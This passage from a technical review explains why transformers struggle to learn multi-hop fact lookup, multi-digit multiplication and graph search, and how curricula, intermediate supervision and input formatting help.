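In the larger world, the network then learned four hops from 100,000 four-hop questions instead of the 2 million it had needed before. Adding the 132,000 easier questions brings the total to 232,000, about a ninth of the original requirement. For three hops, the total fell from 200,000 to 72,000. The number of training steps stayed the same. The number of hardest questions needed still rose with each hop, from 40,000 for three hops to 100,000 for four, but much more slowly than before.

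The order of the questions was essential. A network trained on the same 232,000 questions, mixed from the start, scored 3.7%, and mixing gave no benefit on four-hop questions until the training set included the full 2 million. In the smaller world, however, mixing cut the four-hop requirement from 80,000 questions to 40,000.

Patching at different points in training suggests why the order matters. Without a curriculum, the lookups for the first three hops all appeared together, around step 17,000. The network apparently had to assemble the whole chain before any part of it helped. With a curriculum, each stage added a lookup to those already in place.

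### A lower bound for learning from hard questions alone

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* that a large class of learners faces this kind of search if it trains only on the hardest questions. Their task alternates between facts in the prompt and facts in the weights. Suppose a prompt says that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then asks what day John plays. The fact that a quarterback plays football has to come from the weights.

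The formal version has N items and k rounds. Each round applies a hidden rearrangement πᵢ of the items, which is the same in every example, and then a rearrangement σᵢ that the prompt lists in full:

f(σ, x) = σₖ(πₖ( … σ₁(π₁(x)) … ))

The learner sees the σs, the starting item x and the final answer, and has to work out the hidden πs.

In principle, learning k rearrangements of N items takes about Nk examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Specifying the rearrangements takes roughly kN log N bits, and each answer supplies up to log N bits. With 100 items and four rearrangements, that is about 400 examples.

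A learner in the statistical query model, which sees only noisy averages over the data, does far worse. Wang and colleagues prove that it needs either N^Ω(k) queries or averages accurate to within N^−Ω(k). An average over n examples usually has an error of about 1/√n, so that accuracy would take N^Ω(k) examples, though this conversion is a rule of thumb and not part of the theorem.

The Ω means that the exponent is at least some constant times k, and the constant is unknown. For 100 items and four rounds, a constant of 1 would give 100⁴, or 100 million. A constant of one half would give 10,000, and one quarter would give 100, which is fewer than the 400 examples that any learner needs. The bound therefore can't be used to predict the requirement for a particular task, but it does establish that the requirement grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

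The task is hard to learn because partial knowledge doesn't improve accuracy, much as with parity. A learner that has three of the four hidden rearrangements right and guesses the last at random will answer about 1% of questions correctly, as will a learner that knows none of them, so the two are indistinguishable on average.

The bound assumes that every training example has all k rounds, so it doesn't apply when training includes easier examples with fewer rounds. In a one-round example, the answer depends on a single hidden rearrangement. For a given starting item, the prompt token that lists the correct answer for that round is always in the same position, so gradient descent quickly directs attention to it. Once the first layer has learned all the hidden rearrangements, the second layer learns from two-round examples to join two of the first layer's results. The third layer then learns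 from four-round examples, and so on. The network has to find only one new connection at a time, and log₂ k + 1 layers are enough for the full task.

Wang and colleagues prove that this curriculum works with a number of examples proportional to k⁴N⁶, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For small k, this is more than Nᵏ. With 100 items and four rounds, k⁴N⁶ is 2.6 × 10¹⁴ and Nᵏ is 10⁸. But doubling k multiplies k⁴N⁶ by 16, while it squares Nᵏ. At eight rounds, k⁴N⁶ is 4 × 10¹⁵ and Nᵏ is 10¹⁶, so the curriculum's bound is slightly lower if the unknown constant is 1.

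The theorem covers a simplified network with only attention layers and some weights fixed in advance. The researchers also trained a standard transformer on 100,000 examples. It learned the four-round task from a mixture of one-, two- and four-round examples, but not from four-round examples alone.

Training on a mixture provably works as well as training on a curriculum. Until a layer has learned its part, it outputs a plain average with no information about the example, so the layers above it receive no useful gradient. The layers therefore learn from the bottom up even when the data is mixed.

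This conflicts with the results from Yao and colleagues' larger world, where mixing failed, but the difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. In the simplified network, the prompt has a separate token for every item in every round, so the first layer can look up all the hidden facts at once. Later layers only combine the results, so a logarithmic number of them is enough. A question about Jennifer's instructor's teacher has only a few tokens, and the network can't look up the teacher until it has found the instructor. It has to learn which facts to store at which depth, and a shuffled mixture helps less with that.

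### Facts that training never put second

Yao and colleagues' two-hop training set had 20,000 questions but only 2,000 possible second facts, so the network practiced using each one as a second hop about ten times. A real language model may have read that Austin is the capital of Texas thousands of times without ever having to use that fact as a second hop.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by training an 8-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts. Every fact appeared on its own, and all but 5% could also appear inside two-hop training questions.

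| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in two-hop questions | Seen in two-hop questions | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Seen in two-hop questions | above 80% |
| Seen in two-hop questions | Seen only alone | close to 0% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | close to 0% |

Although the network had stored every fact and trained for up to 3.5 million steps, it could use a fact as the second hop only if that fact had appeared in a two-hop training question.

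To find out why, the researchers first used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an intermediate vector to see which tokens get the highest scores. By layer 5, the bridge entity stood out at the position of the first relation. From layer 6 onwards, the answer began to appear at the position of the second. These results show when the bridge entity and the answer become readable, but not that the bridge entity causes the answer.

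A patching experiment shows that the later layers use the intermediate vector, and that this vector represents the bridge entity regardless of which fact led there. In terms of the Dallas question, the experiment replaced the vector for Texas with one the network had computed for "the state that contains Houston". The network still gave the right answer, whereas replacing the vector with noise lowered accuracy. Late in training, vectors from facts the network had seen only on their own also worked as replacements, which means the first hop isn't what fails.

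The most direct evidence comes from blocking attention in three layers at a time. For a single fact, blocking attention from the relation to the entity greatly reduced accuracy in the lower layers but had little effect in layers 6 to 8. For a two-hop question, blocking attention from the second relation to the first had almost no effect in the lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8. The network therefore looks up a single fact in its lower layers but needs the second fact of a chain near the top.

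So when the network answers a single-fact question, the answer is already present before the upper layers run. A linear map from layer 5 predicted the final vector almost perfectly for these questions, but much less well for two-hop questions. A good linear fit doesn't prove that the upper layers only pass the answer on, but it agrees with the blocking experiment. Training on single facts trains the upper layers to pass on an existing answer but not to look one up.

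If that is right, teaching the missing facts to the upper layers should fix the failure. Zhang and colleagues fed layers 6 to 8 the vectors for an entity and a relation, as layer 5 would supply them, and trained those layers to produce the answer. They used only single facts and no new two-hop questions. Accuracy rose substantially in both failing cases. Having the upper layers share the lower layers' weights also worked, since any fact stored in the lower layers is then available in the upper ones.

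Lunt suspected that networks learn the same thing more than once. The repair is good evidence that they have to do this for stored facts, at least in a small network.

### The identity bridge

A network trained only on single facts, with no two-hop questions, ordinarily can't chain them. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tested this in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* by training networks on facts that lead from a to b and from b to c, then checking whether they could get from a to c.

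The researchers ran a network on the first fact and saved the vector from which it was about to produce b. When they put that vector in place of b in the second fact, the network failed to produce c. This network represents b as an answer and b as an input in unrelated ways, because nothing in the training data requires the two to match. The 8-layer network of Zhang and colleagues shows a similar mismatch. The cosine similarity between its layer 5 vector for a bridge entity and its layer 1 vector for the same entity as an input was −0.003, where 1 would mean they pointed the same way.

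Lin and colleagues found a simple remedy. They added training examples in which b is both the input and the correct output, and called these an identity bridge. When each starting point had only one possible chain, the networks correctly answered nearly all the two-hop questions, though they had never trained on any. When the researchers kept only some of the b-to-b examples, accuracy closely followed the share they kept.

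However, the networks probably weren't doing two lookups. The same remedy works in a model with a single layer that just adds up a score from each token in the question:

score(c) = W(a, c) + W(r₁, c) + W(r₂, c)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two relations, and W is a table of learned scores. Such a model has no second lookup step, so its success depends on gradient descent favouring tables with few independent patterns. The row for b has to score b highly because of the added examples, and c highly because of the second fact. The row for a has to score b highly. In the simplest table, the row for a resembles the row for b, so it scores c highly too. In the earlier example, Dallas acquires a direct link to Austin because its row resembles the row for Texas.

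Lin and colleagues prove that this happens when each starting point has one chain and there are many entities, and that it fails without the added examples. The shortcut gets worse when several chains leave the same starting point, because a's row then has to favour all their answers at once. As the number of chains rose from one to nine, the one-layer model's accuracy fell steadily and GPT-2's fell in step, which suggests that GPT-2 uses the same shortcut. Starting from smaller random weights or penalizing large weights recovered much of the accuracy and brought the vector for "a's first hop" closer to the vector for b, as a real two-step lookup would require.

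They suspect that pretrained language models also rely on direct links. When fine-tuning on single facts taught such models to answer a two-hop question, the answer also became more likely after an incomplete prompt, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of", with no mention of an author. This isn't strong evidence of direct links, because the prompt only makes sense if it is about the author's birthplace, so a model could fill in the author and then do both hops.

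### Answers that appear before the bridge

Invented facts are random, so a network can't guess a new answer from general associations. Real questions offer more clues, and the lookups for them sometimes don't happen in the expected order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) studied two pretrained models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B, on real-world questions of two to four hops.

Llama 3 and GPT-J often failed multi-hop questions even when they got each fact right on its own. Among such questions, Llama 3 correctly answered 59% of those with two hops and 41% of those with three or four. GPT-J correctly answered 44% of those with two hops, 27% with three and 19% with four.

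The researchers used Patchscopes to see what the models had computed at each layer on questions they had answered correctly. This method inserts a vector from one run into a second prompt, which consists of short descriptions of things, and records what the model then describes. If it describes Texas, then Texas was readable in the vector.

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at layer 4.24 on average and the first bridge entity at layer 5.61, whereas a hop-by-hop lookup would make the bridge entity readable first. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. Among questions in which both became readable at some point, they found it in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

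The averages are less striking in other cases. With two hops, Llama 3's first bridge entity appeared at layer 4.61 on average, well before the answer at 10.11. GPT-J kept the expected order even with four hops, with the first bridge entity at 5.37 and the answer at 9.47. Patchscopes is also unreliable in early layers, where it tends to produce common names, such as countries, that may match the answer by chance. After one strict filter for this noise, the gap in Llama 3's four-hop questions shrank to 5.76 against 5.93. The individual counts are harder to dismiss, though they cover fewer than half of the four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly.

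If an answer is readable at layer 4 but the result of the first lookup doesn't appear until layer 6, the answer can't have come from chaining the lookups. It may instead come from a direct association, such as the one between Dallas and Austin, or from the wording of the final relation, which narrows the possible answers. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many loosely related entities at once and that attention in later layers picks out the relevant one.

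A model may not use the answer that appears early. A test of this replaced activations with ones from a run in which noise was added to the subject of the question. In GPT-J, early activations at the last tokens mattered more than those at the subject, and the difference grew with more hops. In Llama 3, they mattered much less than those at the subject. Llama 3, which has the clearest inversion, therefore seems to make little use of the early answer, which is compatible with its output coming mostly from a slower chain of lookups.

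In 2024, Eden Biran and colleagues copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, and models answered more multi-hop questions correctly. The natural explanation is that the models had retrieved the bridge entity too late, and the copying gave them more layers in which to use it. Liu and colleagues reply that the copying may instead strengthen the early recall of the answer. Both explanations predict the improvement, so the result isn't evidence for one over the other.

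## Multi-digit multiplication: a flow that training misses unless guided

A network that multiplies needs few stored facts, since the times table up to 9 × 9 is enough. The hard part is getting the right digits together in the right place. Take 47 × 86 = 4042. The method taught in school works from right to left, and each column adds up the products of the digit pairs that belong to it, plus the carry from the column before:

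| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Running total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The last digit of the running total is the digit to write, and the rest is the carry. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0, the running total in column k is

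t(k) = (sum of aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + ⌊t(k − 1)/10⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down.

To multiply two numbers without written steps, a model has to multiply the digit pairs internally, bring the results for column k to the position where it outputs digit k, and account for the carry. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 digit products, and the fourth digit from the right in the answer depends on ten of them.

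The network can't simply pass the carry from one output digit to the next, because the carry would have to move up at least one layer each time. A two-layer network that outputs eight digits must therefore compute most carries afresh. If it writes the answer from right to left, it can use the digits already written to help find the carries. In the example, the products in the tens column add up to 80 and the written digit is 4. The carry into that column can't exceed 8, so it must have been 4, which makes the total 84 and the next carry 8. The network can find this carry without recomputing 7 × 6. With longer numbers, carries can exceed 9, so the written digit no longer determines them.

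Multiplication is in TC0, so the theory of fixed-depth circuits doesn't rule it out. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, link the difficulty of learning it to sensitivity, the average number of input symbols that would change the output if altered individually. For both parity and multiplication, sensitivity grows in proportion to input length. Hahn and Rofin had earlier found that a transformer can represent such functions on long inputs only with finely balanced weights, which training rarely reaches. In practice, though, multiplication is already hard to learn with inputs as short as four digits.

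### Removing the written steps a few at a time

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained the same small transformer, with two layers and four attention heads, in two ways. Both times it started from random weights and learned from 80,800 multiplications of two four-digit numbers, with all digits written from right to left.

Trained on questions and answers alone, the two-layer network reached about 1% accuracy on both the training problems and new ones. It therefore failed to fit its training data, rather than memorizing the data and failing to generalize. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 did not help, and neither did using a network with 12 layers and eight heads. With a method called implicit chain of thought, the two-layer network solved all 1,000 test problems.

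*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced this version of the method. Training begins with the steps written out between the question and the answer. For 12 × 34, these are 48 (12 × 4) and 360 (12 × 30). The researchers then delete the steps from the left, a few tokens at a time, and continue training until only the question and answer remain. Once the 48 is gone, the model still has to write 360 and then 408, so it needs to work out the missing part internally. Each deletion adds only a little to what the model must compute internally.

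The method needs careful handling. Each deletion changes the loss abruptly, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer's running statistics every time. On seven-digit numbers, deleting 16 tokens per pass instead of eight gave worse results, as did deleting from the right. But with the right schedule, GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 12 layers, learned products far beyond the reach of ordinary training:

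| Digits in each number | Answers only | Implicit chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% |

At 11 digits, the model could no longer internalize all the steps. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used an older version of the method, which trained a model to reproduce the internal states of a teacher model that wrote out its steps. This raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on five-digit numbers from 2% to 96%, but GPT-2 Small reached only 10%.

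Showing the steps in a small share of the examples, without this schedule, is much less effective. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, models trained on such mixtures stayed close to 0% accuracy before reinforcement learning. With seven-digit numbers and steps in 10% of the examples, the model learned nothing from the worked examples in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning had nothing to strengthen.

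### How the successful network stores its products

The two-layer network is small enough for researchers to examine its attention heads one by one. Bai and colleagues found that its first layer gathers pairs of digits and stores the results at positions throughout the text. The second layer then reads the positions that it needs for the next digit. For the hundreds digit, the main storage places are:

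| Position in the text | Digit pairs that the first layer reads there |
|---|---|
| b₀ | a₂ and b₀ |
| b₂ | a₁ and b₁; a₀ and b₂ |
| c₀ (the first digit of the answer) | a₁ and b₀; a₀ and b₁ |

The first two rows supply the products of the hundreds column, and the third supplies those that determine the carry. No clear storage place was found for a₀ × b₀, but as 47 × 86 shows, the written tens digit can compensate for this. The arrangement fits the wiring well because everything the second layer needs is available after the first.

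An attention head outputs a weighted average αA + (1 − α)B, where A and B are the vectors it copies from the two digits. Plotted over all digit pairs, these outputs form a cluster for each value of one digit, and each cluster contains a smaller copy of the same pattern for the other digit (a Minkowski sum). Each output therefore identifies its pair. The head doesn't multiply the digits, but the feed-forward block can compute their product from this output.

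Before the output, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Six simple waves reproduce this pattern with a median R² of 0.99. The fit for the input embeddings is weaker evidence than its median R² of 0.84 suggests, because six free coefficients explain about 56% of the variation even in ten random numbers. Some errors in pretrained models also suggest a separate code for odd and even. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that 92.7% of the wrong tens digits from Qwen3.5-2B had the correct parity, compared with 44% expected by chance. Similar-sized models from Google and Meta didn't show this pattern.

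Bai and colleagues support their account with two other measurements. Changing a single digit in the question affected the right output digits in the successful network, but in the failing network many changes that should have affected the middle digits did not. Probes could also read the running total much more accurately from the successful network. But the evidence for the storage scheme comes from attention patterns averaged over 1,000 problems, and Bai and colleagues didn't patch the stored vectors to confirm that the second layer depends on them.

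### What the failing network learns, and a repair

Trained on answers alone, the network quickly learns the units digit, the tens digit and the leading digit, and later the hundreds digit. It never learns the other four. It first learns the digits for which a few input digits provide most of the information. For instance, the units digit depends on only one product.

The four unlearned digits then account for all the remaining error and all the gradient, but their loss stays level, and adding layers didn't help. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network is stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss. The loss curves would look much the same if the network were in a nearly flat region where the useful part of the gradient was too weak to follow, as with parity.

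Their repair adds a second loss. At each answer position, a simple linear readout from two of the second layer's heads has to predict the running total:

L = L_answer + λ × (average squared error in the predicted t(k))

where λ sets the weight of the extra term. For 47 × 86, the targets would be 42, 84, 40 and 4. With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99%. It learned a similar storage scheme, along with a head that reads all the relevant digits at once.

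Bai and colleagues describe this as learning without chain-of-thought supervision. The model gets no chain-of-thought text, but training it on correct running totals still supervises the intermediate steps. The architecture and the multiplication problems are the same in each case, so the experiment isolates the effect of the training signal. Two layers can express four-digit multiplication, but whether gradient descent finds the right weights depends on that signal.

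### When answers alone are enough

It would be wrong to conclude that a transformer can learn multiplication only if training shows it the intermediate results. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, trained a randomly initialized GPT-2 Small on 300,000 questions and answers, with numbers of one to five digits. They varied only how they wrote the problems:

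| Format | Accuracy on two four-digit numbers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% |
| Answer written from the right | 28% |
| All numbers padded with zeros to equal length | 73% |
| Both changes | 100% |

With both changes and numbers of up to 15 digits, the model was almost perfect up to 12 digits and scored 84% on multiplying two 15-digit numbers. It didn't do well when the maximum was 20 digits.

Padding puts the digits of easy and hard problems in the same positions, so the network can apply what it learns on easy problems to longer ones. A single digit times a four-digit number has only four products, so the answer reveals much more about each of them. The training data for implicit chain of thought contained only full-length numbers, and the lack of easy problems is probably a large part of why ordinary training failed there.

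*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) reports a large effect from an even smaller change. A six-layer transformer was trained on a million padded problems with answers only, written from the left. Putting a space token between the digits raised its accuracy from 1% to 89%. Two other runs with spaces reached 80% and 78%, but the version without spaces was trained only once. Satariyan and colleagues think it plausible that the spaces help by giving the network a position just before each output digit where it can prepare that digit without also having to represent the previous one. The spaces don't make the network deeper, but the experiments don't separate this explanation from the general benefit of having more positions.

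They tested what those positions contain. For one middle digit, they replaced the vector at the preceding space with one from a problem that had the same column sum but a different carry. Making this replacement after the fifth of the six layers changed the output to match the new carry in 84% of cases. The vector may hold the running total instead of the carry alone, since the matched problems differ in both. For the next digit to the left, the carry information first appeared at a neighbouring space and later moved to that digit's own position. So this network learned a usable flow without being given any intermediate results, though it still learned the middle digits last.

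### Multiplication with 321 parameters

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the distance between digits in multiplication comes from writing the numbers in a line. Wei therefore rejects the usual explanation that multiplication is hard because it connects distant digits. Wei instead uses a grid in which the cell in row i and column j contains the product of bit i of one binary number and bit j of the other, which is always 0 or 1.

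Simple local moves then complete the multiplication. Values move diagonally until all products with the same i + j meet in one cell of the first column, where they are added. Starting from the lowest bit, each cell in that column divides its total by 2, keeps the remainder and passes the quotient to the next cell. For 5 × 7, the sums before carrying are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, from the lowest bit up. Carrying gives binary 100011, which is 35.

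Wei trained a neural cellular automaton to carry out these moves. A small network updates each cell from its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The network has 321 parameters and trained for 15 seconds on numbers of two to six bits. In tests, it then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest training length, without error. The tests used 50 pairs at each of the longer lengths. All ten training runs with 321 parameters succeeded, as did three of ten with 81 parameters.

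However, the design contains much of the answer. The input grid already holds every digit product, lined up for addition. Another input channel marks each cell as odd or even, which is half of the carry rule. Wei wrote the correct update rule by hand and used it to compute the correct next state for random intermediate grids, so the network only had to learn one step of a known algorithm. The program also rounds every cell to a whole number after each update, which stops small errors from building up.

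The long-range dependency also remains in the ordinary sense, because the lowest bits can still affect the highest. Wei doesn't count this as long-range dependency, since the effect now passes through a series of local updates. The automaton needed 4,106 updates for 4,096-bit numbers, so its serial depth grows with the size of the problem, while a single pass through a transformer has fixed depth.

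The grid isn't enough on its own either. Five other architectures, including a small transformer, learned single updates perfectly from the same grid but failed when Wei ran them repeatedly on larger grids. Wei argues that layout and architecture have to fit together and can't be judged separately. That may be true, but Wei's setup differs from the transformer of Bai and colleagues in layout, architecture, number of steps and training signal all at once. A more informative experiment would train the automaton only on the final products.

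The experiments with padding and spaces are better evidence that representation matters, since they kept the transformer and the answers-only training. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) tested position labels that mark which digits belong together, on numbers of up to 30 digits. Its models failed without written steps, even on lengths they had trained on. Among models that used written steps, these labels worked better than two other ways of marking position.

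### Pattern matching on computation graphs

Dziri, Lu and colleagues gave the best-known earlier explanation in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They represented multiplication as a computation graph, where each node is an intermediate result with arrows from the values it depends on. They argued that transformers match pieces of this graph to pieces from their training data instead of learning the procedure, a process they called "linearized subgraph matching".

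At the time, GPT-4 answered only 59% of three-digit multiplications correctly. Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was nearly perfect on problem sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones, even when the training data included written steps. The problems it got right were more likely to contain partial computations that had appeared in its training data.

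That correlation is weak evidence of matching, because smaller and easier computations also tend to appear more often. The researchers couldn't check for matching directly because they had no access to the models' activations. High accuracy on new problems wouldn't settle the question either. If the 80,800 training problems of Bai and colleagues used random four-digit numbers, they would include nearly all the 90,000 possible products of a four-digit number and a single digit, so a network could in principle match whole rows of the calculation to ones it had seen in training. The attention patterns suggest that their network works with individual digit pairs instead. GPT-3 may well have relied on pattern matching, but transformers can learn other methods too.

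They also argued that errors compound. If each step fails independently with probability ε and the model rarely recovers, it completes n steps correctly with probability about (1 − ε)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, it completes 100 steps correctly 37% of the time. The formula is right under those assumptions, but it doesn't set a minimum for ε. At a 0.01% error rate, the model completes 100 steps correctly 99% of the time. A model that checks its work can also recover from some mistakes.

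Reasoning models have since made the pessimistic reading hard to defend. Deng told the University of Waterloo that OpenAI's o1 struggled beyond nine digits, whereas GPT-4o had struggled with four. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 scored 97.8% on multiplication at its highest reasoning setting and 14.2% at its lowest. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 (2025), three newer models had answered all 35 questions correctly by June 2026. Longer written reasoning turned out to be a large part of the solution, although Dziri and colleagues had suggested that instructing a model to write its steps couldn't overcome the problem.

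## Graph search: tasks with no informative local clue

In multiplication, one or two digits of the input nearly determine some digits of the answer, and networks learn those first. Some problems about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by links (edges), have no easy part like this. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) introduces one called the cycle task. A network reads a scrambled list of edges and has to say whether two marked vertices are connected. In half the examples, the edges form two separate rings of n vertices, with one marked vertex in each. In the other half, they form a single ring of 2n vertices, and the marked vertices are n steps apart.

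With n = 3, the list might be a→x, m→y, q→a, t→m, y→t, x→q, with a and t marked. Following the edges from a leads to x, then q, then back to a without reaching t, so a and t aren't connected. Fewer than n edges give no information about whether the marked vertices are connected. Every vertex has one edge in and one edge out in either case, and fewer than n edges can't close a ring of n or join the marked vertices. They only form separate pieces of path, and the same pieces are equally likely in either case.

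Ordinary random graphs contain local clues about whether two marked vertices are connected. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges, and it reached about 80% accuracy. But a crude rule reaches about 82% on the same graphs. It predicts "not connected" if no edge leaves the first marked vertex or none enters the second, and "connected" otherwise. On graphs made of rings, where the rule is useless, the transformer predicted "connected" every time and scored 50%. It failed even when the marked vertices were two steps apart.

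### The globality degree

Abbe and colleagues measure how spread out the evidence is with a number they call the globality degree. It is the smallest k for which some set S of k input positions satisfies

I(X[S], P; Y) ≥ 1/n^c

for some constant c. Here X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, P for a count of how often each token occurs in the whole input, Y for the answer, and I for mutual information, which is zero when the evidence and the answer are unrelated. The definition includes the counts because attention can easily average over all the tokens. The parity of all the bits in a string therefore has a low degree, since the number of 1s determines it. The parity of half of n bits has degree n/2, and the cycle task has degree at least n.

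They conjecture that a transformer starting from random weights can efficiently learn to beat guessing on a task if, and only if, the task's globality degree stays constant as the inputs grow. To test this, they trained models with about 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on the cycle task, using 512 new graphs at each step. The number of steps needed to reach 95% accuracy rose roughly exponentially with n. The 10-million-parameter model failed at n = 7 (14 vertices per graph) and above within 100,000 steps, or about 51 million graphs.

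The same small model learned n = 7 when the researchers mixed in rings of every size from 2 upwards, so it did have enough layers for the task. It began to beat chance on the largest size within 30,000 steps. It reached high accuracy slightly sooner when they introduced the sizes in order, moving to the next each time accuracy reached 95%. In small rings, two or three edges can determine the answer, so adding them lowers the globality of the training data. Wang, Nichani and colleagues found the same benefit from easy examples in their chained lookups.

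### What is proved and what is conjectured

Only half of the conjecture has been proved, and only for a variant of the task. In the variant, the edges form either one ring of 3n vertices or three rings of n. The vertices come in groups of three, and each block of three edges connects one group to the next in some order. This is equivalent to the cups problem with three cups and n rearrangements, where the task is to decide whether every cup ends up where it started. Constant-depth circuits can solve this for three cups, so expressibility isn't the obstacle.

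Abbe and colleagues prove that gradient descent still fails. They assume that the network starts with random weights and random position labels, and that every token can read every other. The network then has no initial preference among positions, so if it could learn the task with the blocks in the right order, it could learn it equally well with them in any other order. But reordering the blocks changes the answer so much that the reordered tasks are nearly uncorrelated. The argument for parity in the statistical query model then applies, and the gradient is almost the same as it would be with random answers. The symmetry of the starting weights turns one fixed task into exponentially many, so the proof covers a single task. The simple orthogonality argument couldn't do this for a single fixed parity.

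The theorem doesn't explain the failure at n = 7. Its bound on how much the network can learn is a polynomial multiplied by 2^(−n/12), and the second factor is still 0.67 at n = 7. The experiments also used learned position labels and causal masking, in which each token receives information only from earlier tokens. Abbe and colleagues say that masking or well-chosen position labels could make some tasks of higher globality learnable. The other half of the conjecture, that low globality is enough for learning, has only experimental support.

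### Why writing freely doesn't help

Training still fails when the model can write intermediate steps, which it could use to walk around the ring, if the loss depends only on the final answer. Abbe and colleagues show this by extending their theorem to an "agnostic scratchpad", where the model may write any text before answering. As with Ran-Milo and colleagues' long chains, a single correct step barely changes the chance of a right final answer, so the gradient doesn't reinforce that step.

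The proof averages the loss over every scratchpad the model might write. The same claim for training that samples one scratchpad at a time, as reinforcement learning does, is a second conjecture. Ran-Milo and colleagues avoided this difficulty by including short problems, but here every problem is full length.

Training the model on the correct steps removes the barrier. In the example above, the model would learn to write a, x, q, a and then the answer. Each step requires finding only one edge, so the globality degree is 3 however large the ring is. A transformer therefore learns the task easily even as n grows.

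However, the model also learns how many steps to take. Abbe and colleagues trained it on 24-vertex graphs that needed walks of six steps, then tested it on graphs of the same size that needed 12. It had perfect accuracy on the six-step walks but failed on the longer ones. They fixed this with an inductive scratchpad, which hides every written step except the latest and renumbers the positions, so that step 12 looks exactly like step 2. The model then solved the 12-step walks too.

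The same method extended parity from 30 training bits to between 50 and 55, and addition from 10 digits to 18. A less natural format, which shifts the numbers along at each step, extended addition from 4 digits to 26. The hiding lets a learned step work on longer problems, but the supervision removes the barrier, so someone still has to know the right steps.

### A search algorithm found by training

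The rings involve no choices, since each vertex has only one way out. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues studied graphs with branches in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025). Given a list of one-way edges, a start and a goal, the network has a single forward pass to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. A problem's difficulty depends on its lookahead, roughly the number of steps the network must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

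Random graphs mostly have a lookahead of one or two, and a network trained on them did badly even at a lookahead of five. Saparov and colleagues therefore generated graphs with every lookahead equally common and with the useful shortcuts removed. They trained a six-layer network with one attention head per layer on 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 vertices. It became nearly perfect at every lookahead up to 20, the largest that fits in its input. This training mix may have worked partly because it contained many easy problems, as the successful mix for the cycle task did.

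The researchers then worked out what algorithm the network had learned. They disabled or strengthened individual attention connections to see which ones affected the answer, and used activation patching to find what information each connection depended on. In this network, the column for each vertex holds a set of vertices that it can reach. If the column for vertex 1 records that 1 reaches 3, and the column for 3 records that 3 reaches 5, then the next layer can add 5 to the set for vertex 1. All the columns do this at the same time, so the distance covered can double at every layer:

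| Merges so far | Furthest vertex known to be reachable from 1, on a path 1→2→3→… |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 17 |

This is the same method as combining swaps in pairs, and here gradient descent found it without seeing any intermediate steps. An unbroken series of such merges accounted for at least 92% of the examples at every lookahead, compared with at most 5% in an untrained network. The merges often weren't as large as possible, because the network had more layers than it needed. Saparov and colleagues think a second network, trained on lookaheads up to 12, likewise learned to merge only as far as its training problems required, which would explain why it also solved lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing much longer.

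Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starts for each maximum graph size, up to 50 vertices, giving each network 236 million examples. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero. Making the model larger didn't help. At 31 vertices, models with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters showed no clear relation between model size and the training needed to learn the task. Larger models reached a mediocre solution sooner but stayed there as long as smaller ones.

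I would not read a fixed ceiling into these numbers, though.

The successful six-layer network handled graphs of up to 41 vertices after training on nearly four times as many examples, so part of the failure may come from stopping training early. The tests of model size also used only four random initializations each, and the starting weights matter a great deal in this setting.

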